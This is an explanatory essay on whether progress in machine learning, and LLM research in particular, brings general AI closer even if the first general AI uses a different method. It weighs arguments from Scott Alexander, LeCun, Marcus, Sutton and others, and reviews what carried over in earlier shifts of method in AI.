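# Does progress in machine learning bring general AI closer, whatever method general AI uses?

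## What it means for progress to contribute to general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Most large AI companies pursue it with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can reach general AI. They also disagree about whether, if LLMs can't, the work on them was wasted or still brought general AI closer.

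Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks LLMs are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, as Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, and his new company has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that predict what an action will do in the physical world, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for almost thirty years, similarly calls LLMs "not the royal road" to AGI in *The last few months have been devastating*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers such critics in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He argues that even if general AI needs something other than LLMs, it will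 probably develop from some of the same recent methods and could still arrive by the early 2030s.

Suppose LeCun is right and the first general AI, built in 2035, is a world model. The LLM boom might have brought that date forward from 2038 by paying for chips and training engineers, or pushed it back from 2033 by keeping good people away from world models. It might also have made no difference to the date.

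### The basic terms

In machine learning, a system learns the rules it follows from examples, instead of having programmers write them. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes a program that learns to predict pneumonia from the records of patients with and without the disease. A neural network, one kind of system that can learn this way, consists of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical weight, or parameter. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers.

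An LLM is a deep network with billions of parameters that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The usual design is the transformer, which dates from 2017 and estimates how each part of the text depends on every other part. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a search engine. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means improving a method by giving it more compute, data and parameters. Algorithmic progress means using a better procedure to reach the same performance with less compute.

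A method is a family of ways to build AI that share a learning procedure and a structure. LLMs are one method. Expert systems, which drew conclusions from if-then rules that engineers collected from specialists, were another. A change of method happens when one leading method replaces another. Many authors call these a "paradigm" and a "paradigm shift". Dhar takes the terms from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the theories and practices that a research community accepts as its guide.

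Authors define general AI differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult but leaves out physical skills. A system that never learned to control a robot could therefore meet the 2025 definition but not the 1997 one, so whether a method leads to general AI can depend on the definition used. LeCun dislikes the term altogether because he considers human intelligence highly specialised.

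### Three claims and three denials

"Progress in machine learning brings general AI closer" can mean that every advance contributes, or that the field's progress as a whole does, dead ends included. It can also mean that we can use current trends to predict when general AI will arrive. People confuse these claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The claim about every advance is the easiest to refute, since one useless advance is enough. Even within one method, advances differ greatly in value. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports tests of past improvements to training, most of which gave small gains. Together, these small gains saved less than a factor of ten in compute, and they made up under 10% of the total improvement in an extrapolation to the largest training runs of 2025. Most of the total came from innovations whose benefit grows with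 compute. This doesn't refute the claim about every advance, because the small gains still count, but it shows that a field can progress a long way while most of its individual advances contribute very little.

Whether LLM trends can predict when general AI will arrive is a separate question from whether LLMs contribute to it. Alexander thinks that extrapolating from LLM scaling is the best way to forecast AI, and that it may work even if LLMs fail, because laboratories would carry on with a new method from the point where LLMs stopped. Yarrow, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody should extend a trend without a theory of what causes it. If cheaper chips drove progress in both LLMs and general AI, LLM trends might predict the date of general AI fairly well even though LLMs had done nothing to bring it about. Conversely,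 LLM research could shorten the development of the next method by ten years even if LLM test scores were no use for predicting the date.

The denials differ just as much. Some critics say that the contribution is nil. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that almost all progress in AI so far "has little to do with" AGI, a passage that Alexander quotes and attacks in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. Yarrow is more specific, and names six problems that stand between today's systems and general AI:

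- planning in nested steps
- learning continually after training ends
- learning from video
- learning from few examples
- generalising to new situations
- reliability

On none of them, Yarrow says, have LLMs made any progress.

That claim is too strong, at least for generalising. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten mental abilities at up to 10 points each. On reasoning about novel problems, GPT-4 (2023) got 0 and GPT-5 (2025) got 7. On storing new long-term memories, which is close to Yarrow's continual learning, both got 0. So by this measure, as of 2025, Yarrow was right about continual learning but wrong about generalising. Even scores of zero on all six problems would not show that LLMs contribute nothing, because work on LLMs could still help with those problems indirectly, through better chips or more researchers.

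Other critics say the contribution is negative. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who writes that funding flowed almost entirely to neural networks and weakened the scientific environment for exploring anything else. This is called diversion, the time lost on other methods because a successful one draws away people, money or attention. LeCun makes a similar complaint about Meta. He described the new hires for its superintelligence effort as entirely LLM-centric, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026).

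A last group says that nobody can measure the contribution. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine a general AI that needs ten components working together. With eight of them the system is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. They also suppose that, for any given task, some simple purpose-built program will beat the six-component system. A team more than halfway to general AI would then lose every test to a team that had written a simple program for each test but had not started on general AI. In a later survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) calls tests for finished human-level AI fairly straightforward and tests for partial progress controversial.

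The choice of average makes a similar difference. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities, and the total rises from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide weakness in another, and proposes a family of stricter averages. One of these multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Because both systems score zero for memory storage, their overall scores are also zero, and this measure shows no progress over the two years between them.

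Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they haven't proved their hypothesis. They also recognize that it is convenient for anyone whose own project has few results to show, and insist that they would love to have a good test. If they are right, neither optimists nor critics can use test scores as evidence of whether general AI is getting closer, and a contribution may be large even if nobody can measure it.

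### Contribution in years

The contribution of an advance is how much earlier general AI is expected to arrive with the advance than without it. If general AI is expected in 2040 without the advance and in 2038 with it, the contribution is two years. A negative contribution means a delay. This definition does not imply that an earlier arrival would be good or bad.

An estimate of what would have happened without an advance has to account for what other people would have done. If a second laboratory would have found the same trick six months later, the first one saved about six months, however brilliant the trick. If two laboratories find it in the same week, neither contributes anything on its own, though the trick may save years. The contributions of single advances therefore need not add up to the field's contribution, and one can consistently doubt that every advance contributes while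 accepting that the field does.

Many authors use "progress" to mean something else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean a rise in a system's Legg-Hutter score, which is its expected performance over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. A rise in such a score often goes with an earlier arrival of general AI, but not always. Engineers might raise the score with adjustments that are of no use in any later system, while a failed experiment raises no score but may save years if it steers researchers away from a bad approach. However, estimates of contribution in years have to rest on argument, because no test can show when general AI would have arrived otherwise.

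A small formula helps to keep the arguments apart:

**C = q·a + (1 − q)(t·a − d)**

C is the contribution in years. q is the chance that general AI uses the current method, and a is the number of years the advance saves if so. If general AI uses a different method, only a share t (the transfer) of that saving carries over, and the field also loses d years to diversion.

As an example, let q = 0.3, a = 2, t = 0.25 and d = 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of them. If the method stays, the advance brings general AI 2 years closer, which contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the average. If the method changes, the effect is 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, a delay of half a year, which contributes 0.7 × −0.5 = −0.35. The total is +0.25 years, so the advance brings general AI three months closer on average, even though it causes a delay if the method changes.

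If q is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the total becomes 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, a delay of three months. With these values, the advance brings general AI closer only if q is above 0.2. Two people could therefore agree on how the advance affected other methods and still disagree about whether it helped, only because one of them has more confidence in LLMs.

The claim that progress contributes *regardless of method* concerns only the second bracket, t·a − d, and requires t·a to exceed d. If a = 2 and d = 1, for example, more than half of the saving has to survive the change of method. Good news about LLMs raises q or a and can make C arbitrarily large, but a higher q doesn't change the bracket. Critics who say LLM work is irrelevant to the next method are in effect claiming that t = 0 and d = 0, while those who say it is holding the next method back are claiming that d is larger than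 t·a.

The formula is a simplified illustration. It assumes that general AI will use either the current method or another one, when it might combine several. It treats q as fixed, although each success attracts more laboratories to a method and may make that method more likely to produce general AI first. It also counts everything that transfers as a share of a. This poorly fits the discovery that a method does not work, which is useful only if the method changes. If general AI might never arrive, there is no expected date to subtract from, so it makes more sense to ask how much an advance raises the chance of general AI by, say, 2050.

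### How an advance can help a different method

Progress in machine learning can contribute to general AI most directly through shared ideas. Dhar notes that the transformer, the architecture of LLMs, also works remarkably well on images. Alexander's argument about common ancestors centers on how much of today's technique a future general AI would inherit.

Shared inputs are the chips, software, data, trained people, money and tests that serve more than one method. It is often hard to tell which advances deserve credit for them. In Dhar's account, machine learning took off in the late 1980s and 1990s as databases matured and the internet emerged. AI researchers did not bring those about, so earlier AI gets no credit for them. Likewise, an advance in LLMs contributes only the chips and engineers that would not have existed without it. Money is especially hard to credit, because investors who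 put a billion dollars into LLMs may be diverting it from world models, or they may be creating the interest in AI that allowed LeCun to raise his own billion. The same boom can add to both t and d.

AI systems can also serve as research tools. LeCun agrees that LLMs are getting very good at writing code but denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right about both, LLMs could still advance his own project, since people who build world models write a lot of code.

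Progress can also contribute by showing what fails. Dhar describes the history of AI as a series of bottlenecks, each of which pointed to the next method. Expert systems stalled because turning specialists' knowledge into rules could take years or even decades, so researchers turned to programs that learned from data. Those programs needed people to describe the raw data in terms that a machine could process ("inflammation", "large spots on the liver"), and deep learning removed much of that work. Dhar's account is tidy and written with hindsight. People working on a stalled method rarely agree on what has gone wrong, and they might have learned the same thing sooner from a small experiment than from the experience of a whole industry. Still, when everyone understands why a method failed, the search for one that works becomes narrower.

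### Where one method ends and another begins

All of this assumes that we can tell when the method has changed, which is easy for expert systems and neural networks but has become very hard for LLMs.

A language model can begin as a network that has learned only to predict text. In February 2024 François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), described LLMs as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", working by memorising and interpolating. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so it no longer learns only from text that people wrote. They can add search, which generates many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that pass a check, and tools, which let the system run programs and look things up. They can also wrap the network in ordinary software that determines when to call it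 and what to do with the answer.

When a system built from an LLM stops being an LLM depends on how the term is defined. If an LLM is defined by its structure, the system may never stop being one, because the network in the middle is still a transformer. If it is defined by its learning procedure, the change came with reinforcement learning. If it is defined by the part that contributes most to its performance, the change may have come with search or tools.

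Authors differ on what counts as a new method. Alexander lists training on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024) as landmarks in the development of modern LLMs. Dhar counts LLMs as a new paradigm after deep learning, although both use deep neural networks. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus reports that the core of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, contains a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He therefore considers it neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI, and a win for the approach he has recommended for 25 years. But plenty of ordinary software is full of nested conditionals, and the number of branches doesn't show whether Claude Code uses a different method. That depends on how much of its ability comes from the rules and how much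 from the network they call.

Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure general AI, test whole systems rather than their parts. They point out that developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, and that the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that testing whole systems is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it does not show which part did what, which we need to know to judge contribution *regardless of method*.

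The line between LLMs and other methods is so loose that both sides can claim to be right. Suppose two people agree completely about the future and disagree only about whether a hybrid (an LLM plus, say, a separate memory and planner) counts as an LLM. Both give a 30% chance that general AI will be an LLM much like today's, 40% that it will be a hybrid, and 30% that it will owe LLMs little. They also agree that LLM research brings general AI two years closer in the first case and one year closer in the second, but delays it by half a year in the third.

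| What the hybrid counts as | Chance that the method stays | Average effect if it stays | Average effect if it changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an LLM | 70% | +1.43 years | −0.50 years | +0.85 years |
| A new method | 30% | +2.00 years | +0.36 years | +0.85 years |

The enthusiast counts the hybrid as an LLM and concludes that LLMs will probably lead to general AI, while the sceptic counts it as a new method and concludes that they probably won't. If hybrids count as LLMs, LLM research delays general AI whenever the method changes, so the claim that it helps "regardless of method" is false. If they count as a new method, LLM research helps on average even when the method changes, so the sceptic has to accept that the work on LLMs was not wasted. Anyone who wants to argue about the second bracket first needs to say whether hybrids count as LLMs, and keep to that classification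 when the results come in.

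## The argument that general AI will inherit today's methods

Alexander's case for inheritance in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* turns on how much of a new method would really have to be new. He answers with a comparison to evolution, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI methods form a family tree. Two methods share whatever their latest common ancestor had.
2. The human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so general AI will very likely use neural networks.
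3. Deep learning doesn't match the brain exactly, but it is a reasonable way to put the brain's learning onto computer hardware, so general AI will probably use deep learning.
4. General AI and LLMs therefore probably share a fairly recent ancestor, and the field won't have to start again from nothing.

Alexander gives these landmarks on the road to modern LLMs:

| Date | Landmark | What it added |
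|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple units with weighted connections |
| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron | Extra layers between input and output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, fast chips and large data sets |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | A design that relates every part of a text to the others |
| 2022 | Human feedback, chatbots | Training that favours the answers people prefer |
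| 2024 | Chain of thought | More compute per answer, spent on writing out intermediate steps |

On this tree, an LLM such as Claude Opus 4.7 is closely related to every other chatbot and distantly related to everything else that grew out of the multilayer perceptron. Alexander thinks the best-known critics would keep the 2010 landmark but branch off at the 2017 step. By his account, LeCun expects the first general AI to use deep learning but not LLMs, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

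Alexander offers the list only as "something like" the main discoveries, but it leaves out backpropagation, the part of today's methods that a future method is most likely to inherit. Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, uses this to adjust the weights. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, and almost all neural networks have relied on it since.

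### Inheritance and borrowing

Two branches of research inherit from their common ancestor only the advances made before they split. If world models split from the ancestors of LLMs before 2017, they inherit deep learning but none of the three later landmarks. Read literally, the argument shows that work from around 2010 brought general AI closer. It doesn't show whether work from 2026 does, which is what most people arguing about LLMs want to know. In the formula above, the transfer t is 1 for advances before the split and 0 for advances after it.

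AI methods differ from species, though, because researchers copy freely between branches. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one step at a time, dates from 1997, and the transformer later replaced it in language modelling. In 2024 Maximilian Beck, LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM. They scaled it up with techniques from modern LLMs, which belong to a branch that had split from the LSTM's years before.

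So t can be well above zero for recent work. But once we allow borrowing, we can no longer use the tree to tell how high t is. That depends less on the date of the split than on whether the old part is useful in the new method, which we can only find out by looking at particular methods.

### The brain as evidence

The brain proves that a neural network can have general intelligence, but not that only neural networks can, or that the first general AI will be one. Birds fly by flapping their wings, for example, but the first aeroplanes had fixed wings. Alexander's "very likely" therefore needs some support from neural networks' good record in AI, as well as from biology.

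"Neural network" may also refer to two quite different things in premise 2, networks of biological neurons and artificial networks. A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron well. This difference might only mean that a machine needs more units than the brain has neurons.

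A difference in how the two learn would be more serious. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, but biological synapses mostly carry signals in one direction. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to do this. Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues replied in 2020 that the brain's many feedback connections could do something similar. Neuroscientists haven't settled the matter.

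The better evidence for premise 3 comes from what the brain can learn, whatever mechanism it uses. Jacob Cannell's 2015 LessWrong post, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, describes the brain as a general computer with a universal learning algorithm on top, an idea he says combines other researchers' proposals. Experiments on ferrets support a similar idea. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that they had redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to see with it. If one patch of cortex can learn either sense, a lot of intelligence may come from a general learning procedure. Deep learning is the most successful such procedure that engineers have.

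But "a general learning procedure" is a much broader description than "deep learning". A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least a hundred thousand times as much. Children also see and touch things, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, such a large gap is reason to suspect that the brain's procedure differs from gradient descent on text in some important way. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, accepts that the brain runs a powerful learning algorithm and concludes that general AI may draw very little on LLMs.

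Premises 2 and 3 are therefore plausible but support a weaker conclusion than Alexander draws. They make it likely that general AI will learn, and fairly likely that it will use something we would call a neural network. They leave open whether it will learn the way today's networks do.

### How much work remains

Even if all three premises are true, we can't tell how close general AI is. The methods it would share with today's systems show how much progress has been made, but not how much is still needed.

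If general AI takes 100 important ideas and LLMs share 60 of them, the field is more than halfway there. If it takes 600 and LLMs share the same 60, the family tree looks identical up to the present, but nine tenths of the work remains. Yarrow's view is consistent with all of Alexander's premises. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats the distance to general AI as the time it takes to solve the six problems. Yarrow thinks this time is hard to predict because basic science is hard to predict, and that remains true even if general AI uses neural networks, as LLMs do.

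Alexander has two answers. He estimates how long a new method will take to arrive based on how long ago earlier landmarks occurred, which is discussed later with the other forecasts. He also points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that some of the work won't need repeating, whatever the method is. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 would already have enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

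This second answer is stronger than the family tree argument because it doesn't require the methods to resemble each other, though the new method must be able to use the same machines. Alexander also assumes that a shortage of compute caused the delay before ChatGPT, but developers spent part of those years learning how to make a text predictor follow instructions. A new method could need a similar period of tinkering, which more hardware would not eliminate.

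### An earlier and weaker claim

A more modest version of the argument is much older than ChatGPT. In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, posted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a draft paper on AI systems that build successors similar to themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains why it is difficult for such a system to trust its successors to keep its goals.

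One commenter, Jonah Sinick, objected that nobody knew what general AI would look like. He thought there were so many unrelated models of it that research on any single one was very unlikely to matter. To persuade him, someone would have to show that the paper's model wasn't just one of, say, ten billion equally likely ones. He was nearly as doubtful about AI research in general, which he thought had made little progress on the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought "zero progress" went too far but agreed that most research in his field had nothing to do with general AI.

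The person who replied to Steinhardt was probably Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had helped refine the tiling paper. He argued that even fairly narrow progress on learning was likely to be relevant, and found it hard to believe that machine learning wasn't "taking us closer to AGI in expectation".

"In expectation" means on average over all the ways general AI might come about, weighted by how likely each one is. This standard is very easy to meet. A line of research with a 1% chance of saving two years, and no effect otherwise, brings general AI about a week closer in expectation. The claim can be true even if most papers are worthless, since, as another comment in the exchange pointed out, a tiny fraction of useful ones is enough. It also does little to distinguish machine learning from other fields, as the same comment allowed that optimisation, learning theory, type theory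 and perhaps a dozen others might be almost as relevant. The comment didn't consider diversion, which could turn a small positive average negative.

Sinick made the good counterargument that the impressive systems he knew of relied on brute force and on algorithms that people had designed for one task. He compared building them to proving great theorems one at a time. Each proof might help a little with the next, but building a system that can prove all of them is a different kind of achievement. The reply was that methods were already becoming more general, and that a single algorithm gave the best known approximations for a whole class of constraint problems.

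Events since 2013 have supported the answer. One LLM can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, and nobody designed a separate algorithm for each. This undermines the view that AI is a collection of unrelated techniques, though it doesn't show that LLMs will become general AI. Alexander's family tree is also a reply to the ten billion models. If most of the possible designs for general AI are related, work on one has a fair chance of helping with another.

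### What the proposed replacements would reuse

We can guess at this partly from biology. Several prominent critics of LLMs have also published plans for what they would build instead, so we can check which of today's methods they would keep.

LeCun set out his design in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central component is a world model that uses what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the current input into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the input that comes next, and a third predicts the second list from the first. The model doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details like the exact movement of leaves on a tree. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

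Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is a working example. LeCun and his colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. That version could guide robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories it had no data from. LeCun rejects LLMs as a route to general AI, but V-JEPA 2's networks are transformers, which are also the main component of LLMs. The team also attached the video model to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos.

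Chollet's programme looks less like deep learning. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and proposes solving unfamiliar puzzles by program synthesis. The system searches for a short program that turns each example input into the right output, then runs that program on the new case. The search can be very large, since with 100 possible operations at each step there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. A neural network that narrowed the choice to five plausible operations per step would leave about ten million, which a computer can check. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to develop this combination of neural networks and program search.

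The guide can be an LLM, though it doesn't have to be. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each of Chollet's ARC puzzles and kept the ones that fitted the examples. He reported solving half of the public test set. His method relied heavily on both Chollet's idea of search and a network that had learned to write code from text on the internet.

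Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, departs furthest from current practice. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, proposes an agent that learns from its own ordinary experience, without special training sets. It has no separate training period and keeps learning for as long as it runs. The agent learns to predict its future rewards and sensations, uses those predictions to improve its behaviour, and builds a model of the world to plan with. The plan has twelve steps, and the early ones address basic problems, such as how a simple learner should adjust its own learning rate.

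One of these problems shows why the plan can't just adopt today's networks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy on image tasks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. To fix this, the group kept backpropagation but continually reset a small number of little-used units to random values. They concluded that gradient descent alone isn't enough for a system that has to keep learning.

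In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposes a set of components more than a single design: a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, large stores of knowledge, ways of reasoning over them, and models of people and things that the system updates as it goes. He uses "symbol manipulation" to mean rules that apply to any value of a variable. He describes training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The network failed on odd numbers because its training examples never had a 1 in the last place, whereas the rule "output equals input" works for any number.

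The clearest success of this kind is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A transformer suggests new points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a symbolic program deduces what follows from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Marcus cited the system as a sign that the future of AI is neurosymbolic. Its neural half is a small language model, though it was trained on artificial proofs rather than ordinary text.

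| | LeCun | Chollet | Sutton | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Yes | Yes, to guide the search | Yes | Yes, as one part |
| Gradient descent | Yes | For the guide, not necessarily for the search | Yes, with additions | For the neural part |
| Transformers | Yes in V-JEPA 2, but the design doesn't need them | Optional | Not part of the plan | Optional |
| Large chip clusters | Yes, for training on video | Useful for search, but efficiency is the aim | Not required, but the methods should benefit from more compute | Optional |
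| Pretrained language models | As an add-on | Optional | No | Optional |

The first two rows support Alexander. All four programmes keep neural networks and some gradient descent, so if any of them succeeds, general AI will have developed at least partly from deep learning. The last three rows, which cover most of what the industry has spent money on since 2017, are much more mixed. LeCun would reuse a great deal of that work, while Sutton might reuse hardly any.

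These answers are also about components, and reusing a component may not save much time. Sutton's agents might use ordinary neural networks and still need ten years of research on continual learning. These four are not a fair sample of possible methods either, because they all come from people who have spent decades in or around the field and would naturally start with tools they know. A method from outside the field would be less likely to appear in such a table and might reuse less of today's machine learning.

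### Architectures that perform alike

Some replacements for the transformer already work about as well. A transformer compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM instead update a fixed-size summary with each new piece of text, so they need much less computation for long texts. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao reported that a Mamba model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. The same year, Bo Peng and colleagues found that RWKV, with up to 14 billion parameters, performed about as well as similar transformers.

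Later comparisons mostly agree. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with eight billion parameters on the same data. Pure Mamba models kept up with transformers on many tasks but were worse at copying from their input and learning from examples in it, as expected of a system that has to compress everything into a summary. A hybrid with a few transformer-style layers beat the plain transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. In 2025 Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM with transformers across a wide range of sizes and found that xLSTM performed better for the same compute in typical conditions. The same year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, outperformed a full transformer trained in the same way.

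James Betker, an engineer then at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that models trained on the same data for long enough end up nearly the same, whatever their design. If he is right, LLM progress is mostly progress in data and compute, and it should carry over easily to the next architecture. But architecture has mattered before. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs, an older architecture, fell behind transformers when predicting words that came later in a long text. Today's alternatives to transformers perform similarly to them partly because their designers knew what performance they had to match.

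These systems may instead perform alike because they share a limit. In 2024, William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers and Mamba-style models with a fixed number of layers can't track the positions of five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in a single pass. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about computation. Mamba had seemed likely to do better because it carries a state from step to step.

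That limit proved fairly easy to remove. RWKV-7, from 2025, updates its state in a richer way and can solve such problems, and Mamba-3, from 2026, also improves at tracking states. A transformer can also get around the limit by using chain of thought to write down the position of the cups after each swap. Two architectures can therefore share a weakness that the systems built from them don't have.

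The comparisons can't show which of the two readings is right in general, because the models compared are too similar. Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM and the transformer all learn by gradient descent, nearly always by predicting the next piece of text, and in ordinary use their weights stop changing when training ends. If the main obstacle is continual learning, as Sutton and Yarrow believe, all four would lack that ability and their scores on the standard tests would still be similar.

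They do show how much carries over when the method changes slightly. A laboratory that replaced its transformers with xLSTM could keep its text, its chips, most of its training code and nearly all its staff, so t would be close to 1. But Sutton has a much larger change in mind.

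## What survived earlier changes of method in AI

Researchers have changed AI's leading method several times, and some of those changes were much larger than a switch from transformers to xLSTM. What they kept and discarded each time gives a rough idea of how high the transfer t can be.

### From hand-written rules to statistical learning

Most of an expert system's value lay in its rules. Mycin, a Stanford program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, had several hundred. XCON, which the computer maker Digital used to work out the parts for each order, grew to thousands. These rule bases lost nearly all their value when researchers turned to learning from data, because a learning program needs examples, such as patient cases, rather than rules that link symptoms to diseases. The market for Lisp machines, special computers for running expert systems, also collapsed in the late 1980s.

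Cyc, the largest rule base, did little better. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Dhar writes that it fell short of its designers' hopes because people rely on too much knowledge that they never put into words.

The ideas of older AI survived better than its rules. Programs now learn decision trees from data, but the trees still consist of if-then questions. Expert systems were bad at combining uncertain rules, and in Dhar's account this problem prompted the development of graphical models, which represent knowledge as a network of probabilities. Judea Pearl, who did much of that work, had previously written a textbook on search, a core topic of older AI.

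The data came mostly from people who weren't thinking about AI. In the late 1980s, for example, IBM researchers built a statistical translation system from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. Researchers also reused one piece of hand-written knowledge. In 1985 the psychologist George Miller began WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words by meaning, and more than twenty years later it supplied the categories for the image collection ImageNet.

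### From perceptrons to backpropagation

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Whenever it gets an example wrong, a simple rule nudges the weights towards the right answer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a single layer of these units can't do certain things, such as tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Extra layers solve that problem, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't train them, because the examples don't give the right answer for a unit in the middle of a network.

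Backpropagation can train those units too. Like the perceptron, it uses weighted sums and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the perceptron's hard threshold with a smooth curve, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves a threshold unit's output the same, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Their rule extended one that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960 for a single layer. Control engineers had already used some of the mathematics in the 1960s to plan flight paths.

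Not much else carried over. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine stored its weights in motor-driven dials, so its hardware was no use to people working with digital computers. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and most of the people who revived neural networks in the 1980s hadn't worked on perceptrons. The central idea survived, but 17 years passed between Minsky and Papert's book and the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

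### From hand-designed image features to deep learning

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photos worked in two stages. Engineers designed features, such as a summary of the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch. A program, often a support vector machine, then learned to classify images from those features.

The ImageNet competition asked programs to sort photos into 1,000 classes. The best entry of 2010 and 2011 got 25.8% wrong, as Dotan and Milli report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020). In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, got 16.4% wrong. By 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning.

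AlexNet used data, chips and a basic design that others had already developed. Fei-Fei Li's group had collected ImageNet for computer vision in general, and nobody entered a deep network in the first two years of the ImageNet competition. AlexNet's creators trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989.

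The field lost the features and much of the skill of designing them, though software that builds 3D models from photos still uses some of the features. Most of the researchers stayed and learned the new method.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

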